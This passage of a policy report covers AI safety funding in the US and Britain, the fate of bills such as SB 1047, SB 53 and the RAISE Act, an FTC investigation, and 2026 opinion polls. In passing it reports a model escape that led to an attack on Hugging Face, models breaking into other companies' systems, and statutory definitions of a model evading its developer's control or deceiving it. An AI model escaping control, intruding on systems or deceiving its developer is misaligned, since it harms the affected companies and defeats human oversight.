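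The British figures come from DSIT (2025), the government department that contains the AI Security Institute. In the table, the American fiscal year starts in October of the year before, and the British financial year starts in April. The NIST totals leave out projects that members of Congress requested for particular places. These projects added $663 million in 2026, and including them would make the agency look much better funded than it is.

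| Year | US institute | All of NIST | British institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $10 million | $1,157 million | £66 million |
| 2026 | up to $10 million | $1,184 million | £60 million planned |
| 2027 | $28 million requested | $854 million requested | £60 million planned |

Other documents give slightly different American figures. Gates and Szakal put the center's funding at $11 million currently and $28 million for 2027. Their $17 million increase includes $0.9 million for inflation and similar adjustments. The House Science Committee leaves those adjustments out and gives $27 million for 2027.

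The administration asked Congress to raise the center's budget about two and a half times while cutting the rest of the agency. In NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, AI is the only research line that would grow, from $56 million to $73 million. Quantum science would fall from $90 million to $62 million and biotechnology from $57 million to $38 million. The request suggests that officials were not trying to defund the center, since they could have cut it along with the other programs and cited the deficit.

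According to Gates and Szakal, however, the money is supposed to "accelerate AI innovation" and secure American dominance over foreign competitors. The request is therefore not an endorsement of AI safety. The House Science Committee reports that $11 million of the roughly $16 million in new program money would pay for testing the capabilities, vulnerabilities and security threats of AI systems. The other $5 million would go toward publishing evaluations and promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values." The testing is recognizably safety work, but some of the $5 million could pay for checking whether chatbots are too liberal.

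The administration also submitted the request in April 2026, five months before Trump called an AI takeover a hoax, so it is not evidence of how the hoax posts affected funding. The 2028 request will be a better test, especially if Congress has raised the center's budget by then. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Obernolte in July that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

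Trump's earlier attempt to cut NIST also had little to do with AI. For 2026 he requested $325 million less than the year before and accused the agency of funding courses that promoted a "radical climate agenda," according to MeriTalk. A House panel rejected the cut and proposed an increase. General hostility to federal science is a more plausible explanation for these proposed cuts than views on superintelligence.

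The government still spends far more on AI than on AI safety. According to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026), the administration has pledged $5 billion to boost the use of AI in government-backed science while overall research funding declines. That is nearly 180 times the $28 million requested for the center. The gap is consistent with officials thinking AI is useful and mostly harmless, but any government will spend more on using a technology than on testing it, and Congress settled on $10 million for the institute under Biden, who took the risk seriously. Skepticism is more likely to have held back growth in safety funding than to have caused a cut, which makes its effect hard to see in a budget.

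Britain's planned reduction in funding from £66 million to £60 million is a cut of about 9 percent before inflation. DSIT says that £60 million a year until 2030 will "maintain current operations," which suggests ordinary thrift. In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If it spreads the money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute will have £100 million a year. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the increase to the summer's security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. The Treasury's explanation mentions cyber and biological threats, so the incidents probably contributed to the increase, and officials funded safety because they saw it as security.

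### Staff and publications

The British institute has more than 100 technical staff. NIST has 93 posts for all its AI work, including the center's, and the 2027 request would add 34. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts the center's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's.

The center has also had trouble keeping leaders. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026), which cited the news site The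 Information.

The center had meanwhile stopped publishing its evaluations. In June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House to let it resume, arguing that publication would help the United States compete (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). By November the center still had not resumed publishing, and ABC News reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings to please technology companies. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

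This is the most serious change in the American record, and its cause is unclear. An administration that wanted to play down the danger would have reason to keep unflattering test results private. But the center may also be withholding results because they describe how to carry out cyberattacks, or it may be struggling to publish after losing two directors in four months. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. Budget figures would not reveal the problem, because testing models costs the same whether the center shares the results with everyone or only with the White House.

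### Philanthropic and company money

Private donors funded AI safety research years before governments did, and some still spend more than the American institute. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving that November, invited proposals for about $40 million in technical safety research, four times the institute's annual budget. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies started a fund of just over $10 million for independent research, about one year of the institute's budget.

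The companies' spending on their own safety teams is probably much larger, but it is difficult to count. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could reasonably call the work either safety research or product development. Companies can also abandon their commitments. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligence, and it dissolved the team less than a year later, when Jan Leike resigned.

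Dependence on this money makes the field easier to dismiss. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving, was also an early investor in Anthropic. Skeptics of AI risk can say he pays researchers to worry, and critics of the industry can say he pays them to trust Anthropic. Neither charge is evidence that any particular result is wrong, but funders choose which questions researchers study. A young scientist who concluded that superintelligence was harmless might reasonably expect less interest from a foundation that considers it a grave threat, and one who found a flaw in a sponsor's flagship model might also worry about losing funding.

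Public programs also rely partly on private money. NSF's program used money from Open Philanthropy, and the British alignment fund's backers include Anthropic and Amazon. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, and the lab can spend them only on the companies' own products. The AI Security Institute says its close work with AI companies gives it "privileged access" to how they develop models. It needs that access to test unreleased systems, but a company that disliked its findings could give it less.

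If politicians withhold public money from a field because they distrust the billionaires and AI companies that support it, the field becomes more dependent on those supporters, which gives skeptics a stronger argument against it. In 2023, the House committee advised funding the work publicly and holding it to ordinary scientific standards. Doing so would break this cycle, but it would also require governments to let researchers publish results that embarrass companies or presidents.

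## AI laws passed, blocked and repealed

Governments can pay for tests of frontier models, but only a binding rule can make a company act on the results. Between 2023 and 2025, American officials wrote several such rules. A president repealed one, a governor vetoed another, and two more became law only after their sponsors weakened them. Some opponents doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe, but most of the officials who made the decisions gave other reasons.

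### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. By June it covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million worth of compute to train, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 1047* (2024). Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, guard the model against theft, and be able to shut down every copy under its control. The bill would have barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, or of a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. The developer would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2028, pass outside audits.

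Trade groups such as the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed the bill, as did Google, Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz. Most of them argued that it would slow innovation, discourage companies from releasing models that anyone can download and modify, and intrude on a federal responsibility. Some opponents also doubted the danger. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed existential risk as an illusion.

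Wiener made concessions in August, including dropping the proposed state regulator, Fortune (2024) reported. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its harms. A nine-member board remained, but developers would not have had to follow its guidance on preventing risks, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*. As passed by lawmakers, *SB 1047* still let the state attorney general sue developers and protected employees who reported dangers.

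The AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, found in three polls that summer that between 59 and 70 percent of Californians supported SB 1047. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce described the bill differently and found only 28 percent in favor. The gap suggests that many respondents knew little about the bill and reacted to the pollster's summary of it.

The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia article. Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that he objected mainly because the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security."

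In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) also said that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California and warned against "curtailing the very innovation" that helps the public. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve.

Newsom probably vetoed the 2024 bill mainly because of the burden it would have placed on an industry that is very important to California. His objection to its size threshold can't fully explain the veto, because a year later he signed a law that had the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations but required much less of the companies. He would probably have accepted the threshold in 2024 if the bill's requirements had been lighter.

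### The repeal of Biden's order

President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require companies to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. The order did not require companies to get permission to train or release a model. In an AI Policy Institute poll soon afterward, 69 percent of voters supported the order, including most Republicans.

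Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of Biden's other orders. Republicans had promised this in their 2024 platform, arguing that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Trump later called the order an "attempt to paralyze this industry."

None of these reasons depends on doubting that AI is dangerous, and Trump might have revoked almost anything Biden had signed. But the companies already ran safety tests, so sending the government the results was a small burden. A president who worried about catastrophe could have kept that requirement and repealed the rest. Trump may not have done so because he was indifferent to the risk, or even skeptical of it.

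### The Senate's 99 to 1 vote

With no federal rules on the way, the companies worried mainly about state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Supporters argued that 50 sets of rules would raise costs, especially for small companies, and help China catch up. In the Senate, Ted Cruz changed the measure so that states with AI laws would lose access to some federal broadband money.

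Seventeen Republican governors objected to the ban, as did 40 state attorneys general from both parties. Most of the objections were about protecting children, artists and consumers, and about the right of states to govern themselves. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to preserve her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. She negotiated a five-year version of the ban with Cruz, then abandoned it and backed an amendment to remove the ban. The Senate adopted the amendment on July 1 by 99 votes to 1.

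Cruz himself voted for the amendment because by then the ban was certain to lose, so the vote count greatly overstates how united senators were. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group, found that voters opposed such a ban by about three to one.

Senators were thinking mostly about children and country singers, and superintelligence had little to do with the result. The result still mattered for it, because California and New York remained free to regulate frontier models.

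### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

After his veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their June 2025 report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the bill as taking a "very light-touch approach." A company that trains models with more than 10²⁶ operations and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law does not specify what the plan must achieve. Developers must also publish a report on each new model, tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days, and respect whistleblower protections.

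The statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control" of its developer or user, if this could result in more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The legislators evidently considered loss of control a plausible risk.

Wiener still had to weaken the bill "to address opposition concerns," in the committee's words. He removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's annual revenue. Companies also do not have to publish their assessments of models they use only internally, though they must give the state a confidential summary.

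The change in which incidents companies must report may matter more. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 required them to report when a model acted on its own in a way that clearly raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. SB 53 mostly covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior. Companies might therefore not have to report an escape like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

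Anthropic supported SB 53. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, while the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet wanted further changes. The Senate had passed an earlier version 37 to 0. Newsom signed the final version exactly a year after his veto.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Companies and investors objected that it would drive AI businesses away and add to the patchwork of state rules. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after the sponsors agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines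 to $1 million and $3 million, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office to oversee developers.

Before Governor Hochul weakened the RAISE Act, the AI Policy Institute found that more than 80 percent of New Yorkers supported it. California's SB 53 seems to have attracted less polling. In both states a popular idea became law, but in a form the largest developers could easily accept.

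### The December 2025 order against state laws

In late 2025, some Republicans again tried and failed to ban state AI laws through Congress. An early draft of an executive order with the same aim had leaked on November 20, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). Trump signed the final version on December 11.

Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump's Executive Order* (2025) explains that a president cannot override state laws by order because only Congress can preempt them. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out the indirect methods Trump used instead. He told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary to list the most onerous ones. States on the list could lose some broadband money, and agencies were to consider attaching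 similar conditions to other grants. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress. The bill was to leave in place state laws on child safety and the states' own use of AI, along with most state data center rules. These had been among the main points of contention that summer.

Trump argued in the order that America was in a race with its adversaries, that a patchwork of state laws was especially hard on start-ups, and that some states were forcing ideological bias into AI models. His example was a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms. He did not mention superintelligence or deny that AI could cause a catastrophe. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act later that month, and by June 2026 Illinois had a frontier safety law too.

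### A bipartisan draft and a stalemate

Trump issued another order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It created voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models instead of the 90-day review that Sacks had opposed.

Two days later, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the bill would make developers with revenue above $500 million publish safety plans much like those California requires. Its definition of catastrophic risk is also similar, but a company could owe up to $1 million for each day of a violation.

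In exchange, the bill would block states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use the models, and their attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. Trahan's office wrote that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized," but the draft bill does not distinguish federalizing these laws from preempting them.

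Safety groups led the opposition to the draft. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would keep states from responding to new harms while Congress stalled. His group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but thought it offered too little in return for preemption. Obernolte and Trahan had presented the draft as a request for comments, so these groups may have been bargaining for a better version.

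Coxon's resignation brought new attention to the subject in September. By the middle of the month, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). Two weeks later, the only one with a plausible chance of passing before the November election was a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs (News From The States, *‘Dumbfounds us all’*, 2026).

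The White House offered a voluntary agreement instead. On September 29, AI companies signed a pledge to police themselves, and Vice President Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with them rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump compared the pledge to a constitution, but the companies were already doing most of what they promised.

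### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The day after the pledge, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over safety risks. Walker's *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026) reports that the inquiry had begun that summer, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. On October 14 the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas more than 50 pages long. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) quotes a spokesperson confirming them.

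In the subpoenas, the FTC asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms* (Curi, 2026). The FTC also planned to make executives testify. The agency enforces a federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A company that advertised strong safeguards while its models were breaking into other companies' systems might have deceived its customers, which is probably why the FTC wants the marketing documents.

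This investigation shows that officials who dismiss AI catastrophe may still act against the industry. Andrew Ferguson, the agency's chairman, has accused AI companies of trying to panic Americans into supporting rules that would keep smaller competitors out. Someone who thinks the companies are lying about the danger also has a reason to investigate them. Ferguson has said that companies should not release unsafe systems, and using existing law is consistent with Trump's view that the courts can deal with bad AI.

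In October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Ferguson co-chairs, announced that AI companies must immediately report and fix safety incidents. The announcement followed what the task force called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems. Within two years of repealing Biden's reporting rule, the administration thus wanted reports of its own. Actual incidents seem to have changed its conduct more than warnings did.

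Still, an FTC case is a poor substitute for a law on frontier models. The agency usually acts after a company has misled or harmed someone, and it can't make every developer test its next model. An investigation that depends on the president's appointees could also favor the president's friends, or end when the press stops covering the incidents. State officials are using similar laws. Florida's attorney general asked a court to restrict OpenAI in September, and a group of attorneys general sued the company in October over the safety of its chatbot.

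### Plans for the new Congress

In November, Democrats won control of the House and the Senate, taking at least seven Republican Senate seats (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). They plan several AI bills for January, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report. Trahan wants independent experts to test leading models against safety standards and wants to clarify when companies are liable for harm. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency to police AI companies. Chuck Schumer, who is likely to lead the Senate, counts electricity costs among his priorities.

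Trump can veto all of this. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a blog post from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) treats the veto as a chance for a compromise on light rules. Democrats can do some things without Trump's consent, such as making executives testify under oath. Technology shares fell sharply two days after the election, partly because investors feared that Congress would slow AI and partly because they doubted that spending on data centers would pay off.

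### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union has a general AI law, which Congress has not passed. The EU's AI Act took effect in August 2024, though many of its duties began later. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, a threshold one-tenth as high as California's. Developers must test such models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. A large company can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, or $600 million if its revenue is $20 billion. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million.

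In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and lending, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It argued that the technical standards were not ready and that European companies needed lower costs. The duties for frontier models had already begun in August 2025 and would not be postponed. The proposal therefore weakened protection against discrimination more than against loss of control, which partly supports Kayser-Bril's complaint that present harms get neglected.

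### What stopped or weakened the American measures

| Measure | Main objections | Public opinion | Outcome | Part played by doubt about catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 | Innovation, left-wing bias | Mostly in favor | Repealed in 2025 | Possible, but Trump gave other reasons |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Innovation, size threshold, federal power | In favor in most polls | Vetoed | Some opponents doubted the risk, but Newsom did not |
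| Ban on state AI laws, 2025 | States' rights, children, artists | Opposed | Removed from the bill, 99 to 1 | Little |
| SB 53, 2025 | Cost, patchwork of rules | Little polling | Weakened, then signed | Little visible |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | Cost, patchwork of rules | Strongly in favor | Weakened, then signed | Little visible |
| Order against state laws, 2025 | States' rights, limits on presidential power | Opposed to the general idea | In force, but cannot itself override state laws | Trump did not use the argument |
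| Great American AI Act, 2026 | Preemption | Most voters want new federal rules | Draft | None among the safety groups that opposed it |
| Bills of September 2026 | China, innovation, trust in existing law | Most voters want new federal rules | Stalled | Probably some |

The closest example of skepticism about AI risk blocking legislation is from September 2026, when President Trump called AI takeover a hoax. Bills needed either his signature or a majority large enough to override his veto. But he had opposed mandatory rules long before then, and Congress had only weeks left before an election. The bills would probably have stalled even if he had instead objected only that they would benefit China.

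When sponsors weakened SB 53 and the RAISE Act, cost and conflicting state rules were the main public objections. The voluntary reviews of June 2026 followed objections about speed and China. Someone who believes AI is dangerous could make any of these arguments.

However, an argument that a rule costs too much often depends on an unstated estimate of risk. Suppose a rule would cost companies $1 billion and reduce the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth. If the chance of the disaster is 5 percent, the rule prevents an expected 0.1 × 0.05 × $1 trillion = $5 billion in damage, which is more than it costs. If the chance is 0.1 percent, the rule prevents only $100 million, which is less than it costs. Two officials could both say that the rule costs too much, one because they doubt the disaster will happen and the other because they doubt the rule would prevent it.

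The alternatives that opponents accept are better evidence of their views than their statements. Newsom rejected a demanding California bill and signed one that cost little to comply with, as someone who believed in the risk but worried about cost would do. Trump repealed a reporting rule that also cost little to comply with, then resisted mandatory rules until incidents embarrassed the companies, which suggests that he saw little danger to begin with. The Chamber of Progress opposed both of these California bills, so it may object to almost any binding state rule on frontier models, though the committee cautioned that groups might not have had time to react to the last amendments.

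### Why popular measures fail

Political scientists disagree about how closely American policy follows public opinion. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro's *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983) examined 357 substantial changes in opinion between 1935 and 1979. When policy also changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion in about two-thirds of cases, and more often on issues people cared about.

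Martin Gilens and Page (2014) were more pessimistic in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, a study of 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002. Even when 80 percent of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43 percent of the time. Once they accounted for the preferences of affluent Americans and interest groups, the average citizen's views had almost no separate effect. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) replied in *When Do the Rich Win?* that affluent and middle-income people agree on about nine policies in ten, and that when the two groups disagree, the affluent get their way only slightly more often.

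Both sides accept that many popular proposals fail. If a change with 80 percent support usually fails, a bill with 60 or 70 percent support can be expected to fail too, so the failure of a popular AI bill is not by itself evidence that a campaign of doubt defeated it.

Part of the reason is that a bill can fail in many places. California lawmakers could have overridden Newsom's veto of SB 1047 with two-thirds of each chamber. The 30 senators who had voted for the bill were enough, but its 48 votes in the Assembly were 6 short of the 54 needed. In the US Senate, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. A 2013 proposal to expand background checks on gun buyers had the support of 54 senators and about 90 percent of the public, but it failed.

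The political scientist James Q. Wilson pointed out that a law is especially hard to pass when its costs fall on a few and its benefits are spread among many. A frontier safety law might cost a handful of companies millions of dollars each, so they hire lobbyists to read every draft. Each citizen gains a slightly lower chance of disaster, which few people will write to a legislator about. Pepper Culpepper argues in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010) that companies do best when voters aren't paying attention, because expertise and access then matter more than how many people support a position. According to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026), AI was rarely the headline issue in the 2026 campaign, even after the alarm of September.

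Legislators may also misjudge what voters want. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), by Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes, surveyed senior congressional staff and found that many were wrong about opinion in their own districts. Staff who relied more on business groups tended to make larger errors. Even a legislator who knows that most voters want AI rules doesn't know whether they would accept three years of preemption to get them.

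These obstacles make existing law hard to change, so they have sometimes helped people who want limits on AI. Attempts to ban state AI laws failed partly because a ban required a new federal law, which opponents only had to block. Public opinion has most clearly affected AI policy by helping to preserve states' power to regulate.

A federal AI safety law would face the same obstacles in 2027. Democrats held 47 Senate seats before the election, so seven gains would give them 54 if they lost none of their own. They would then need 6 Republicans to end debate on most bills and 13 to override a veto. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at Raymond James quoted by Claims Journal, thinks a crisis could create enough support. He also says Democrats could put AI rules into a bill that Congress must pass every year. In December 2020, Trump vetoed one such bill, the annual defense bill, partly because it did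 not repeal a law that protects social media companies from lawsuits, and Congress overrode him within days.

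## What opinion surveys show

Surveys in 2026 consistently found that most Americans were worried about AI and wanted more regulation of it. These findings are less useful to legislators than they seem, because few pollsters asked how much the issue mattered to people, and the size of a majority often depends on how pollsters ask the question.

### The main surveys of 2026

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania has the best evidence of change during the year because it surveyed mostly the same people twice. The polling company SSRS questioned 1,330 adult citizens for the center between February 17 and March 20, and 1,320 between June 16 and July 19. Both surveys included the same 1,241 people.

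The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 65 percent of respondents in the first survey wave and 68 percent in the second said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, rather than "too much" or about the right amount. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years fell from 42 to 39 percent. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

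Opposition to data centers changed much more. The share of respondents who opposed building new ones in their area rose from 49 percent in the first wave to 61 percent in the second, while support fell from 21 to 14 percent. The increase was almost the same among people who answered both times, so a different mix of respondents can't explain it. Opposition grew in four months without Americans becoming gloomier about AI, which suggests that they were reacting to the data centers themselves, perhaps because of electricity prices or local news. Frequent users of AI were much less likely than people who never used it to expect it to have a negative effect on the country (29 percent against 54), but they opposed data centers nearly as often (60 percent against 64).

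Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a telephone poll of 1,397 adults that the university ran on March 19–23 with its own schools of computing and business. Compared with April 2025, people had become more negative:

| Quinnipiac's question | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my day-to-day life | 44% | 55% |
| AI will do more harm than good in education | 54% | 64% |
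| AI will reduce the number of job opportunities | 56% | 70% |
| The government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% | 74% |

Only 30 percent of employed people were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete.

In *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which reports Gallup's annual survey with Bentley University, 39 percent of adults said AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent in 2025. This is well below Quinnipiac's 55 percent, but Gallup asked about society rather than daily life. It also let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52 percent chose, while 9 percent said it does more good. The two polls on data centers differ for a similar reason. In March, Quinnipiac found 65 percent opposed to one in their community, while the Annenberg center, which let people choose neither side, found 49 percent.

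Whether opinion got worse in 2026 also depends on the starting point. Gallup's figure for harm was already 40 percent in 2023, so the increase in 2026 only reversed two years of improvement. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan organization that pays for its own polls, has asked since 2021 whether people are more concerned than excited about AI. The share who said they were rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, after ChatGPT became popular. It was 52 percent again in August 2026, according to TechSpot's *Pew survey*. By this measure, most of the change came three years before the political fights of 2026.

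Public dislike of AI can coexist with support for AI research. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin online survey of 2,519 adults from October 2025. The university, its alumni research foundation, the Morgridge Institute and the John Templeton Foundation paid for it. On five-point scales, 49 percent of respondents gave AI one of the two highest ratings for risk to society, and 26 percent did so for benefit. Yet 61 percent supported research involving AI, and only about a quarter agreed that creating AI is wrong regardless of the benefits.

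Americans are unusually worried about AI compared with people in other countries. In Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a survey of 25 countries that did not include China, half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with 34 percent in the median country and 16 percent in South Korea. American opposition is therefore a poor guide to how much public pressure other governments would face to sign a treaty limiting AI.

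### Polls taken after September 8

Several organizations polled Americans after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and President Trump called an AI takeover a hoax. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 18, 2026), most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted development to slow down but not stop, and they were hopeful about scientific advances.

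The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults on September 24–28. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The question did not mention any drawbacks, so people had little reason to disagree. The answers about other goals are more informative because people rated them lower. About half said promoting innovation was extremely or very important, and slightly fewer said the same about competing with China, which Trump and David Sacks had used as a main argument against new rules.

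Two-thirds of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but neither party had a clear advantage on the issue. Twenty-three percent trusted Democrats more to handle it, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither.

Pew surveyed 5,273 adults on October 12–18. Park (2026), in *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, reports that more people worried that AI was moving too fast, and that many more expected it to harm the environment and schools. Young adults accounted for much of the increase in concern about the environment and schools, neither of which Coxon warned about. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports similar majorities in an October poll by ABC, The Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos.

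When Reuters and Ipsos asked Americans the same question in August and December, the share who considered AI bad for humanity rose from 47 to 52 percent, according to the Russian news report *Больше половины американцев назвали ИИ вредным для человечества* (Lenta.ru, 2026). Only 13 percent saw a positive effect on society, according to the Greek news report *ΗΠΑ* (Newpost.gr, 2026).

If Reuters and Ipsos interviewed about 1,000 people each time, a common size for such polls, chance alone could produce a change of 4 or 5 points. Even if the increase is real, Coxon may not have caused it. Lenta.ru links the growing fear to recent failures in transport and banking systems, and data centers were in the news throughout the autumn. The polls are consistent with the September warnings having had a modest effect or no effect.

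### Party and age

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Youngest adults | Oldest adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 74% | 70% |
| AI's effect on the country will be negative | 41% | 36% | 47% | 30% |
| AI's effect on jobs will be negative | 66% | 50% | 69% | 50% |
| Oppose new data centers in my area | 69% | 54% | 70% | 57% |
| Very concerned about AI | 49% | 28% | 35% | 31% |
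| AI is very risky for society (top two ratings) | 49% | 47% | 57% | 44% |

The first four rows are from the second wave of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, whose youngest group is 18 to 29 and oldest is 65 or over. The fifth is from Quinnipiac University, which compares people born in 1997–2008 with people born in 1928–1945. The last is from Eom and colleagues, whose youngest group is 18 to 25.

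Democrats are more worried than Republicans, but majorities of both want more regulation. The gap between the parties is widest on regulation, at 22 points. It is 21 points on Quinnipiac's question about concern, but the table counts only the strongest answer to that question. Adding people who were "somewhat concerned" shrinks the gap to 11 points.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that in the survey's first wave, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said Kamala Harris would have regulated AI better than Donald Trump had. That 65-point gap was the smallest among the survey's eight issues, and the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were about 75 points. But the question largely measures what people think of Harris and Trump, so it probably overstates how much the parties disagree about AI itself.

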